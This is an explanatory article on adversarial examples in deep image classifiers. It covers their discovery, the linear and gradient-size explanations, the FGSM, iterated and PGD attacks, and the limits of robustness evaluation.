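# Adversarial examples in deep networks: linearity, decision-boundary geometry, the limits of defences, and the step to audio attacks

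## What an adversarial example is and how it was discovered

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed by a small, deliberately chosen amount so that a machine-learning model answers wrongly. In the standard case, a neural network correctly labels a photograph of a dog, but labels it an ostrich after a program shifts the pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice. Random noise of the same size almost never has this effect. Researchers have also produced adversarial examples for speech recognition, video, text and malware detection, but they worked out most of the theory on images. The name comes from *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks*, a 2013 paper by Christian Szegedy and six co-authors, though similar attacks on simpler models are older.

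In their survey *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) define an adversarial example as an input that somebody designed to cause a mistake and that still resembles a valid input to a human. Nobody knows how to write this resemblance as a formula, so researchers usually replace it with a limit on how much the input may change, and most of the numbers in this literature depend on that substitution.

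### The classifier and its boundary

An image classifier is a function that takes a list of pixel values, x, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and returns one raw score, or logit, for each class. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has three values per pixel, so x contains 150,528 numbers. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of them all. The class with the highest probability is the predicted label, ŷ(x).

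Training uses a measure of error called the loss, L(x, y), where x is the input and y is its true class. The loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to y. It is near zero when that probability is close to 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. A training program computes how the loss varies with each weight and adjusts the weights to lower it. An attacker can instead hold the weights fixed and differentiate the loss with respect to the pixel values. The result is the input gradient, which has one entry for each pixel value and gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest.

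Each image is a point in a space of 150,528 dimensions. The network divides this space into regions, one or more for each class, and the decision boundary is the surface between them, where the two highest scores tie. An adversarial example is a point close to a natural image but on the wrong side of the boundary.

To define "close", we measure the size of the perturbation δ, the list of changes to the input values. Its L-infinity norm is the largest single change, max |δᵢ|, and its L2 norm is the Euclidean length, √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …). Under an L-infinity limit of 4/255, every value in the image can change by up to four of the 255 brightness steps in a standard image file. Under an L2 limit of 1, a single value can go from black to white, or all 150,528 values can change at once by about two-thirds of a step each. The limit on the chosen norm is called the perturbation budget, ε. An adversarial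 example for a correctly classified x is then any x + δ for which ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and ŷ(x + δ) ≠ y.

An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce one particular wrong answer t. Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute input gradients directly, while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls the white-box assumption very strong but justifies it as a test against the worst case. Real attackers often use simpler methods. NIST describes a study in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked uncertain. The attackers had used cropping, masking and blurring, without any optimisation.

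### Why measured robustness is an upper bound

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a model labels correctly. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, define robust accuracy as the share of images that the model labels correctly both unmodified and under every perturbation within the budget.

An image counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under every allowed perturbation. *RobustBench* (2020), a public benchmark of defended models, notes that computing the exact share of robust images is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, which in practice puts it out of reach for large ones. Evaluators instead run an attack on each image and count the image as robust if the attack fails. A successful attack proves that the image is not robust, but a failed attack may have missed a perturbation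 that works, so the measured figure can be too high but never too low. Mathematical certificates give a lower bound, which is often well below the true figure.

The distinction hardly matters for an undefended network. Doldo and colleagues attacked an ordinary classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with an L-infinity budget of 4/255, and the median image needed three gradient steps. For defended models the distinction can matter a great deal. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) compares attacks on a classifier of handwritten digits trained to resist L-infinity perturbations. Under an L2 budget, a standard gradient attack and the paper's own attack gave robust accuracies more than 22 percentage points apart on the same model, a difference due only to the quality of the search. Such gaps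 are one reason why Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) wrote in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that most papers proposing defences are "quickly shown to be incorrect".

The way an evaluator combines results from several attacks can also mislead. Suppose an evaluator tries ten attacks and each fools the model on a different tenth of the images. If the evaluator reports only the most successful attack, the error rate is 10%, but an attacker who can choose the method for each image would succeed every time. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, therefore recommends counting an image as a failure if any attack succeeds on it. This is still only a lower bound on the true error, but a much tighter one.

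Robust accuracy is also an average. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) points out that a score of 90% at ε = 4/255 gives no information about the inputs that are easiest to attack, which may be the ones an attacker cares about.

### Evasion before deep networks

In *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) trace the first attacks on learned classifiers to 2004, when Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek, studied spam filters. The filters were linear. Each word carried a weight, and the filter added up the weights and compared the total with a threshold. Spammers, who stood to gain from getting past the filter, could misspell the words that counted most towards spam and add words typical of legitimate mail. If they started with the heaviest weights, they needed only a few changes and the message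 stayed readable.

Many researchers hoped that nonlinear classifiers would be safer. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov attacked their own detector of malicious PDF files. The detector was a nonlinear support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes by the widest margin it can. Their most aggressive strategy succeeded on 0.025% of the malicious files. They supposed that the nonlinear transformation hid the useful features from an attacker. Biggio and Roli disagree, arguing that the attack suited linear classifiers and was too weak for a nonlinear one.

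Šrndić and Laskov also co-wrote the refutation, *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), which was first presented the same year, 2013. The paper starts from a classifier with a continuous score g(x), positive for malicious inputs and negative for legitimate ones. The attacker begins with a malicious input x⁰ and looks for the x with the lowest g(x) within a maximum distance of x⁰. The search repeatedly takes a small step against the gradient of g, moving the point back to the edge of the permitted region if it has strayed outside, until the score stops falling.

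In a demonstration on handwritten digits, an attack made a linear classifier label a "3" as a "7", although the altered image looked only faintly like a 7. A more practical test used PDF files, which the detector represented by counts of about 100 keywords. Removing content tends to corrupt a PDF, so the attacker could only add keywords. Adding five to ten almost always got a file past the linear support vector machine. The attack worked nearly as well when the attacker planned it on a substitute trained on only 100 samples, with labels obtained from the real detector.

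Small neural networks seemed much harder to evade, mainly because their score was almost flat far from the boundary. The gradient there was close to zero, so the search stalled after a few steps. Biggio and colleagues then added a term that drew the search towards regions full of legitimate files, and evasion became considerably more successful. Flat or useless gradients later also made many defences of deep networks look stronger than they were, a problem known as gradient masking.

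### The discovery in deep networks

According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy's team found the same phenomenon while trying to see what a deep network had learned. The team searched for the smallest change to an image that would alter its label. They expected visible changes to the background or to the shape of the object, but the changes they found were almost imperceptible.

In Scale AI's interview *Christian Szegedy*, Szegedy dates the finding to 2011. He had planned a paper called "Blind Spots in Neural Networks" but says he was "too lazy to publish it", and the examples went unpublished for almost two years. Wojciech Zaremba then proposed a joint paper on several odd properties of networks. Some of the intended contributions dropped out, and adversarial examples took up most of what remained. ICLR (2024), a leading machine-learning conference, made the paper runner-up for its first Test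 of Time award, crediting it with helping to start research on both adversarial attacks and defences.

The authors posed the search as a minimum-distance problem. Given an image x and a wrong label t, find the perturbation r that solves

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to ŷ(x + r) = t and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

where n is the number of input values and the last condition keeps the result a valid image. The first condition is awkward for an optimiser, because a predicted label jumps from one class to another and has no slope to follow. Szegedy and his co-authors therefore replaced it with a penalty:

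minimise c‖r‖ + L(x + r, t) subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

The loss is low when the network assigns high probability to t. Increasing the weight c favours a smaller perturbation over reaching the target label, so a large c may leave the label unchanged. The method searches for a value of c that keeps r small and still produces the label t. For each c, it solves the problem with box-constrained L-BFGS, a standard routine that estimates a function's curvature from its recent gradients and keeps every variable within fixed limits. If the loss were convex, with a single valley, this would give the exact minimum distance. A deep network's loss is not convex, so the method finds a perturbation that produces the label t but may not be the smallest.

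Searching for the smallest perturbation that changes the classification differs from the attack of Biggio and colleagues, which limits the distance from the original input and shifts the model's score as far as possible within that limit. Biggio and Roli think the difference matters for security. A minimal perturbation shows how sensitive a model is, but it leaves the input barely across the decision boundary, where a slight adjustment of the model could undo the misclassification. An attacker who can change the input more therefore has good reason to use the full distance allowed.

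The perturbations were tiny. On AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012, the average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065. Distortion is the root-mean-square change per input value, √(Σrᵢ²/n) for a perturbation r of n input values. With pixel values between 0 and 1, 0.0065 is less than two of the 255 brightness steps. The paper shows randomly chosen images that the network all labelled "ostrich" after the change.

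A second experiment, on the MNIST collection of small grey-scale images of handwritten digits, separated the size of a perturbation from its direction. Adversarial noise of about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to 0%. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, some sixteen times as large, left the digits barely readable to a person, yet the network still classified 51% of them correctly. The 0% accuracy is less informative than it looks, because the researchers built each perturbation to defeat the model they then tested. The small size of the distortion is the more important result. Random noise spreads over hundreds of directions, most of which do not bring the image much nearer to the boundary, whereas an optimiser can put the whole perturbation into the few that do.

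### The first guess: rare but dense

The result seemed to conflict with the networks' good performance on new images, since misclassified inputs lay very close to nearly every test image, yet ordinary test images were almost never among them. Szegedy and his co-authors tentatively suggested that adversarial inputs form a set that has extremely low probability but is dense, much like the rational numbers. A number drawn at random from the real line is almost certainly irrational, yet there are rationals arbitrarily close to it. Similarly, small pockets of misclassified inputs might lie near virtually every image, even though random sampling hardly ever hits one.

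This does reconcile the two observations. When Cosma Shalizi presented the paper to a reading group at Carnegie Mellon University, an audience member said that a classifier could be wrong on a dense set without affecting its average error. Shalizi agreed, but suggested in his *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)* that it would be hard to prove "that there is a countable dense subset of adversarial dogs".

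The analogy with the rational numbers fails if taken literally. A network's scores vary continuously with its input, so if the correct class scores strictly higher than the others on an image, it also does so throughout some small ball around that image. That ball contains no errors, whereas every interval of real numbers contains rationals. "Dense" can at most mean that there is an error within some short distance of nearly every image, which restates the finding. It does not explain why the distance is so short, why gradient methods find the errors so easily when random sampling does not, or why many of the perturbations also fooled separately trained networks.

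The paper also looked for instability in the network itself, using the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can stretch the distance between two inputs. Multiplying the bounds for the separate layers gives a bound for the whole network. Shalizi found this unpersuasive as an explanation because the calculation gives only an upper bound, and the constant describes the worst stretching anywhere in the input space, which may occur far from any real image.

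One result of the MNIST experiment is harder to reconcile with the idea of pockets. A linear classifier with no hidden layers was among the models that fell to 0% accuracy at a distortion of about 0.06. Such a model assigns each class a single convex region with flat sides, so it has no pockets. Its adversarial examples were still about as close to the original images as those of the deeper network.

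## The linear explanation and the gradient-sign step

A year after the first paper, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that a linear response is enough to make a classifier vulnerable when it has many inputs, and that deep networks respond to small changes almost linearly. They rejected the earlier idea that the vulnerability comes from extreme nonlinearity. Their argument also gave them a way to compute adversarial examples in a single step.

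The linear explanation starts from the precision of the data. An ordinary 8-bit image file cannot record a change smaller than one brightness step, or 1/255 of the range. If no pixel changes by more than that, a classifier should give the same answer, but a linear classifier with enough inputs may give a different one.

### How small changes add up

Like the early spam filters, a linear classifier for two classes compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold. The sum is the score, w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ. A perturbation δ changes it to

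w·(x + δ) = w·x + w·δ

Suppose the attacker wants to raise the score and may change each input by at most ε. The products wᵢδᵢ do not affect one another, so the attacker can maximise each one separately. The best choice is to add ε where the weight is positive and subtract ε where it is negative. This gives

δ = ε·sign(w)

w·δ = ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn

where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. No other perturbation within the L-infinity budget moves the score further. To lower the score, the attacker reverses every sign.

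Suppose a classifier has 10,000 inputs with weights of size 0.01, and an attacker can change each input by up to 0.01. Each change can contribute 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 to the score, so together they can shift it by 1.0. If the attacker chose the signs at random, most contributions would cancel. The sum of n random signs is typically about √n, here 100, so the score would shift by about 0.01 in either direction. The worst perturbation is therefore about 100 times as effective as a random one of the same size. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the factor is about 390.

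Goodfellow and colleagues called this "accidental steganography", after the hiding of messages in ordinary pictures. A linear model responds only to the part of an image that lines up with its weights, even if other patterns in the image are much stronger. An attacker who knows the weights can add a faint pattern that lines up with them.

### The gradient-sign method

Deep networks are nonlinear, but engineers build them largely from linear parts. A rectified linear unit, a very common component, outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. A maxout unit outputs the largest of several linear functions. Sigmoid units flatten at both ends, but designers tune them to operate mostly in the nearly straight middle. This linearity makes networks easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues suspected that it also makes them easy to fool, and that a perturbation designed for a linear model would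 work on a deep one.

To construct it, they replaced the loss with its first-order approximation around the image:

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g·δ

Here g is the input gradient. The first term on the right is fixed, so the attacker only needs to maximise g·δ. This is the problem of the linear score again, with g in place of w, and it has the same solution:

δ = ε·sign(g)

The attack, called the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), moves every input value by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of the gradient. If the approximation holds, the loss rises by ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries. FGSM needs one gradient calculation per image, whereas the L-BFGS search of the first paper needs many. The reduced computation also made it practical to train networks on adversarial examples.

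The step uses the gradient's sign because the budget is set in the L-infinity norm. This norm limits each pixel separately, so the attacker does best by changing every pixel by the full ε, even one with a tiny gradient. Under an L2 budget, the best step follows the gradient itself, δ = εg/‖g‖₂, and makes the largest changes to the pixels with the largest gradients.

For logistic regression the method involves no approximation. This model has a linear score s = w·x + b, where b is a constant, and labels y of +1 or −1. Its loss is log(1 + e^(−ys)), and the input gradient is

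g = −y·w / (1 + e^(ys))

The denominator is always positive, so the gradient's length changes as the input moves, but the sign of each entry stays the same everywhere in the input space. If we ignore the limits on valid pixel values, a single step in the direction −y·sign(w) therefore gives the largest possible loss within the budget, and an attacker gains nothing by recomputing the gradient partway. In a deep network the signs can change along the way, so the first gradient may be a poor guide for the rest of the step.

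Even in softmax regression, which extends logistic regression to more than two classes, some signs in the gradient may change during the step. The gradient mixes the weights of all the classes in proportion to their current probabilities, and those probabilities change as the input changes.

### What one step did to real classifiers

Goodfellow and colleagues tried the method on several models. Most of the tests used the MNIST digits, and one used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.

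| Model | Images | ε | Error under attack | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | MNIST, 3s and 7s only | 0.25 | 99% | not given |
| Softmax regression | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| Radial-basis network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

Without an attack, logistic regression confused 3s and 7s only 1.6% of the time.

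On MNIST, a budget of 0.25 is a quarter of the range from black to white, far above the 1/255 that motivated the argument, and anyone can see the change. The authors defended it by arguing that MNIST pixels are nearly all either ink or blank, and that people still read the digits without difficulty. The budget of 0.1 on CIFAR-10 is on a different scale, because the authors first processed the images to give their values a standard deviation of about 0.5.

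The best-known example in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* used a much smaller budget. GoogLeNet, a network trained on ImageNet, labelled a photograph as a panda with 57.7% confidence. After one gradient-sign step with ε = 0.007, it labelled the image as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. On GoogLeNet's input scale, 0.007 corresponds to one brightness level in an 8-bit image, which is about the smallest change the file can store. The example covers only one photograph, so it gives no error rate.

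The radial-basis network provided a contrast. Its units respond to the distance between the input and a stored centre, and the response drops quickly in every direction. A linear score keeps growing as the input moves further from the training data, whereas this network's confidence falls. It misclassified 55.4% of the attacked digits, but with an average confidence of only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean ones. This fits the linear account, although the error rate is weaker evidence because it comes from a single gradient step, and gradient masking may have hidden further adversarial examples. The authors also tried to build a defence from deeper networks with similar units, but every version that resisted the attack had a high training error.

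They tested the same contrast by feeding 10,000 images of pure Gaussian noise to several MNIST classifiers and counting a mistake whenever a model gave any digit a probability above 0.5. The maxout network made this mistake on 98.35% of the images, softmax regression on 59.8% and the radial-basis network on none.

The authors moved an image of a 4 along the gradient-sign direction and plotted the ten class scores of a maxout network against ε. The scores followed nearly straight segments, and the wrong answers persisted over a wide range of ε. Misclassified inputs therefore fill long continuous stretches of this line, which is hard to reconcile with the explanation that adversarial examples lie in tiny scattered pockets. The authors also found that the errors did not come from quirks of individual networks that would average out. An ensemble of twelve maxout networks still misclassified 91.1%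 of the adversarial examples computed against it.

The experiments show that the sign of the input gradient is a very good direction for an attack, but they give less evidence about why. A loss that curves upwards along the step would also produce high error rates, and an attack with a budget of 0.25 does not have to be efficient to succeed.

### Whether the clean score grows as well

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, thought the central argument had a gap. The attacker's shift, εmn, grows in proportion to the number of inputs, n, but the clean score w·x is also a sum over n inputs. If the pixel values and weights keep the same distribution as the image gets larger, they argued, the clean score grows in proportion to n too. The ratio then stays the same, so the extra dimensions give the attacker no advantage.

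They tested this on MNIST 3s and 7s, using linear support vector machines. One classifier used the digits at their usual 28 by 28 pixels, and the other used them enlarged by interpolation to 200 by 200, which multiplies the number of inputs by 51. The researchers added a little noise to both sets, and both classifiers had a 2.7% error rate. The L2 perturbation size at which 99% of the test digits were misclassified was 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Both equal a root-mean-square change of about 0.16 per pixel. The attacked digits looked equally altered at either size.

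Whether this defeats the linear argument depends on how fast the class signal grows. In the example with n = 10,000 inputs, weights of size m = 0.01 and ε = 0.01, suppose the threshold is zero and each pixel's average value lies a distance d from the midpoint between the classes, on the side its weight favours. The average clean score is then mdn. Random variation in the pixels, if independent with standard deviation σ, adds noise of about mσ√n.

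Suppose first that d is 0.3, so every pixel carries clear evidence about the class. The clean score is 0.01 × 0.3 × 10,000 = 30, and the attacker's shift of 1.0 hardly matters. The attacker needs ε = d = 0.3 to bring the average score down to zero, whatever the number of pixels. Tanay and Griffin are right in this case, because the signal grows in proportion to n.

Now suppose that d is only 0.005 and σ is 0.25. Each pixel alone is weak evidence of the class, but the average clean score is 0.5, with noise of 0.25. That is two standard deviations on the correct side of the threshold, so the classifier makes about 2% errors. The same shift of 1.0, which changes each pixel by one twenty-fifth of its ordinary random variation, moves the average to −0.5. The average is then two standard deviations on the wrong side, and the error rate rises to about 98%.

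In this second case, if inputs are added while clean accuracy stays the same, the signal needs to grow only as fast as the noise, like √n, while the shift still grows like n. The attacker's advantage therefore grows like √n, and the budget needed to fool the classifier falls like 1/√n.

Enlarging a digit by interpolation almost guarantees the first case, because the new pixels are close copies of their neighbours and carry the same evidence, so the signal grows like n. The experiment refutes the claim that more dimensions always make a linear classifier easier to attack, but it does not cover problems where a classifier gets its accuracy by adding up many very weak clues.

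### A linear problem with no adversarial examples

Tanay and Griffin also built a problem in which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The left half of each 100 by 100 pixel image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. They trained a linear support vector machine on 5,000 images of each class, and it separated new images perfectly. Its weights were close to zero on the left and equal on the right.

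An attacker who starts from a black-sided image and follows the gradient turns the right half grey. The label changes when the grey is midway between black and white, where a person would also become unsure. If the attacker continues, the image becomes a member of the other class. The model is linear and its output depends on 5,000 inputs, yet an L-infinity attacker needs a budget of 0.5 to change the label.

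The formula εmn still holds here. With weights of 1, a budget of 0.01 shifts the score by 50, but the clean score is 2,500 from the threshold because every pixel on the right carries the full class signal. This is the purest n-like case. Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that a linear model *can* have adversarial examples if it has enough inputs, and the half-noise images don't contradict this. But they also wrote that linear behaviour in high dimension is sufficient to cause adversarial examples, which is false without some condition on the data and the weights.

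Tanay and Griffin also questioned the evidence from MNIST. The perturbations that fool a linear classifier there are easy to see and resemble the average 3 minus the average 7. The panda's perturbation was invisible once added to the image and looked like fine-grained noise on its own. They doubted that the MNIST result explained the panda. They proposed instead that the decision boundary tilts towards the data along directions in which the training images barely vary.

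### Gradient size and input dimension

The √n case is also what a newly initialised neural network looks like, whatever the images. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, kept the general approach of Goodfellow and colleagues but corrected the rate. The formula εmn grows like n only if the average weight m stays fixed, and in practice it does not. Before training, engineers draw the weights of a neuron at random with a variance inversely proportional to its number of inputs, d. This keeps the neuron's output at about the same size however many inputs it has. A typical weight is therefore about 1/√d, and the worst-case shift is

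ε × (1/√d) × d = ε√d

The clean output does not grow, because the initialisation was designed to prevent that. Vulnerability therefore grows like √d rather than d.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the same rate holds at initialisation for fully connected and convolutional networks of rectified linear units, almost regardless of how the layers are arranged. To first order, an L-infinity attack raises the loss by ε times the L1 norm of the input gradient, the sum of its absolute entries, and this norm grows like √d. The number of paths from a pixel to the output increases with the network's width and depth, but the smaller weights along each path exactly compensate. The theorems do not cover residual networks, in which some connections skip layers, or trained networks, whose weights are no longer independent.

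The evidence for trained networks is experimental. The researchers enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels a side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, and trained a similar convolutional network at each size. They attacked the networks with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small gradient steps and brings the perturbation back within a set budget after each one, here 0.08% of the pixel range. The L1 norm of the gradient still grew in proportion to √d and vulnerability grew with it, while accuracy on clean images did not change. They repeated the experiment on 12 groups of ImageNet classes, shrinking large photographs instead of enlarging small ones, and found much the same dependence on size. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, also found that smaller distortions are enough to fool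 a network at higher resolution, but left open whether the images or the networks are responsible.

The CIFAR-10 result seems to contradict Tanay and Griffin, who also enlarged small images but found no effect. The difference is probably due to the classifiers. If each pixel is copied 64 times, a classifier can cancel the effect of the enlargement by giving all the copies the same small weight. A well-regularised support vector machine does roughly this. A deep network starts with unrelated random weights, and ordinary training does little to even them out because doing so does not improve accuracy. In support of this view, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that gradients were much larger on test images than on training images and that the gap grew like √d, which suggests that the networks kept their initial character away from the training data. Stronger regularisation, through training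 on PGD examples, weakened the dependence on image size and eventually removed it.

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are highly correlated, and a higher resolution adds detail without removing anything, so it should make classification easier. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues concluded that researchers should look for the fault in the networks rather than in the images.

They also checked how much of the damage the first-order term explains. They trained many CIFAR-10 networks with different methods and strengths of regularisation, then attacked them with PGD at 0.5% of the pixel range, just over one brightness step. The average gradient norm predicted vulnerability almost exactly, whatever the regularisation method. Training on one-step adversarial examples gave nearly the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability as training on PGD examples. So for small convolutional networks and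 small perturbation budgets, steep gradients account for most of the vulnerability.

### Proofs for random networks

High-dimensional geometry may explain why errors lie close to most inputs, but *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) points out that it does not explain why a method as crude as FGSM finds them. Theorists have made progress on the second question by studying networks with random weights. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021) proves the claim in its title, and the 2022 paper extends the proof to fully connected networks with more layers and other activation functions. Daniely and Mehalel (2026) do the same for convolutional networks in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*.

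Their proof gives a precise meaning to "linear enough". Let f be the network's score for a two-class problem, with the class decided by its sign. With high probability over the random weights, three things hold:

- the score at the input x is at most some constant a in absolute value;
- the gradient of f at x has length at least C;
- within a distance 2a/C of x, the gradient changes by at most C/3.

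The gradient therefore has length at least 2C/3 throughout that neighbourhood. An attacker who follows it downhill for a distance of 2a/C lowers a positive score by at least (2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3, which is more than a, so the sign flips. The full proof shows that one straight step of constant length is also enough. If most input values are well away from zero, such a step is about 1/√d times the length of x, which is essentially the smallest change that could work.

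The theorem requires smooth activation functions, a constant number of layers and layers that do not widen too much. The larger limitation is that it applies to networks with random weights, which nobody uses in practice. Training could make the gradient smaller, or make it change direction over a shorter distance.

### How far the linear approximation reaches

In *How Local Is Local Enough?*, Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues (2026) measured how far an image can move before a trained network departs from linearity. They studied seven image encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numbers for a classifier or another program to use. For each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they moved the image in a fixed direction until the actual change in this list differed from the linear prediction by more than 10% in size or direction. They expressed the distance in grey levels,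 where one grey level is a root-mean-square change of one brightness step per pixel.

The linear prediction was accurate only for very small perturbations. Along random directions, it stopped being accurate for the median image at between 0.05 and 0.31 grey levels, depending on the encoder. Along the direction to which the encoder was most sensitive, it stopped being accurate before 0.1 grey levels for at least 90% of images. The panda perturbation was one grey level, so a step like it ends well outside the linear range.

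This rules out a literal version of the linear explanation for such encoders, but not a weaker one. The encoder's output moved less than predicted along the most sensitive direction, but an attack can still succeed if the loss rises enough to change the label, and in an undefended network a smaller rise than predicted may be enough. Szymkowiak and colleagues measured the encoder's output, not the loss along the gradient sign, so the size of the shortfall for FGSM itself remains unknown. They also found that in CIFAR-10 residual networks with random weights, the linear range along random directions shrank in inverse proportion to depth, while after training it was nearly the same at every depth. Proofs about random networks of fixed depth may therefore be a poor guide to trained ones.

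Multi-step attacks give another reason to doubt the linear explanation. On a linear model, one gradient-sign step is the best possible attack. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) argues that the linear theory does not easily explain why PGD, which takes many steps, does better than the one-step FGSM on real networks, and that local nonlinearity must matter. The objection is sound, but it concerns PGD's additional success, not the many images that FGSM fools by itself.

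Recent measurements of the decision boundary support the 2014 argument's claim that errors fill broad regions rather than isolated pockets, but count against its claim that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, found that the boundary is close to CIFAR-10 images in dozens of independent directions and in most directions between them. They also found that adversarial training, which makes networks more robust, makes the boundary flatter. If excess linearity caused the vulnerability, a successful defence should bend the boundary more. The result is easier to reconcile with Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, who attribute the vulnerability to the size of the gradient. An almost perfectly linear function can still be robust if its slope is gentle, as the half-noise images show.

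Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, write that researchers still do not agree on the basic mechanism behind adversarial examples. They propose superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and a small change to one disturbs others. In toy models, they could alter robustness by changing the amount of superposition, and alter superposition by changing robustness. In ResNet18, a standard image classifier, they showed only that adversarial training changes superposition, which leaves open whether superposition is the cause there or a side effect.

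## Attacks that search in many steps

A single gradient-sign step is the best attack on a linear two-class model. In a deep network, however, the gradient changes along the step, so a long step may end where the loss is no higher than at the start. Most later attacks take many short steps and recompute the gradient after each one.

### A boundary that one step misses

Take an input with only two values, and let u and v be the attacker's changes to them, measured in brightness steps. Suppose the correct class leads the only other class by

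f(u, v) = 2.5 − u − v + v²

The label changes when this lead falls below zero. The attacker has an L-infinity budget of 3, so u and v can each range from −3 to 3.

The gradient of f is (−1, −1 + 2v). At the starting point it is (−1, −1), so the lead shrinks fastest if both values rise. One full gradient-sign step therefore goes to (3, 3). The linear approximation predicts a lead of 2.5 − 3 − 3 = −3.5 there, well past the boundary, but the true lead is 5.5, more than twice its starting value. A shorter step in the same direction also fails, because the lead along that diagonal never drops below 1.5.

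Now suppose the attacker takes three steps of size 1 and recomputes the gradient each time.

| Step | Gradient of f before the step | Move | New point | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−1, −1) | (+1, +1) | (1, 1) | 1.5 |
| 2 | (−1, +1) | (+1, −1) | (2, 0) | 0.5 |
| 3 | (−1, −1) | (+1, +1) | (3, 1) | −0.5 |

Raising v helps only until v reaches 0.5. The attacker can see this from the second gradient in time to reverse direction, and the third step crosses the boundary within the same budget.

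### The iterated gradient-sign method

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, applied the same procedure to ImageNet photographs. Starting from x₀ = x, they repeated the update

xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ + α·sign(gₖ))

where gₖ is the input gradient at the current image xₖ and α is the step size. The clip operation moves any value that has strayed more than ε from the original back to the limit, and keeps every value within the valid pixel range. They set α to one brightness step and took slightly more steps than an input value needs to travel the full distance ε, for example 20 steps for a budget of 16.

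On ImageNet, an untargeted attack often only changes the label from one breed of sled dog to another. Kurakin and his co-authors therefore added a targeted version, which lowers the loss for the class the network considers least likely. With changes limited to 16 brightness levels, the Inception v3 network labelled 36% of a random sample of images correctly after a one-step attack, 28% after the iterated untargeted attack and 1% after the least-likely-class attack.

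They also varied the budget on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The one-step attack roughly halved accuracy at a budget of two brightness steps, but accuracy fell little further until the budget exceeded 32. If the network were linear, a longer step would keep raising the loss.

Recomputing the gradient helps much more when the attacker wants a particular wrong class than when any wrong class will do. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, compared the one-step and iterated methods on Inception v3, looking for the smallest budget at which each succeeded. In untargeted attacks, both methods always succeeded, with an average budget of 0.004 of the pixel range, about one brightness step. When the attacker had to reach a randomly chosen class, the one-step method succeeded on only 2% of images, however large the budget, while the iterated method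 succeeded on 99%, with an average budget of 0.01.

### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the general form of this attack. After each step, it replaces the current point with the nearest point inside the budget. For the L-infinity norm, that means clipping each value separately. For the L2 norm, the attacker steps along the gradient rather than its sign, and shrinks the whole perturbation to length ε if it is longer than that. PGD usually starts at a random point within the budget, and a careful evaluator runs it from several starting points and keeps the best result.

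Since the loss has many local maxima, this search could easily get stuck at a poor one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, tested this by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended at many different points, in nearly perpendicular directions, but the final losses for any one image were very similar. Some of the perturbations pointed against the gradient at the original image, so a single step along that gradient could not have found them.

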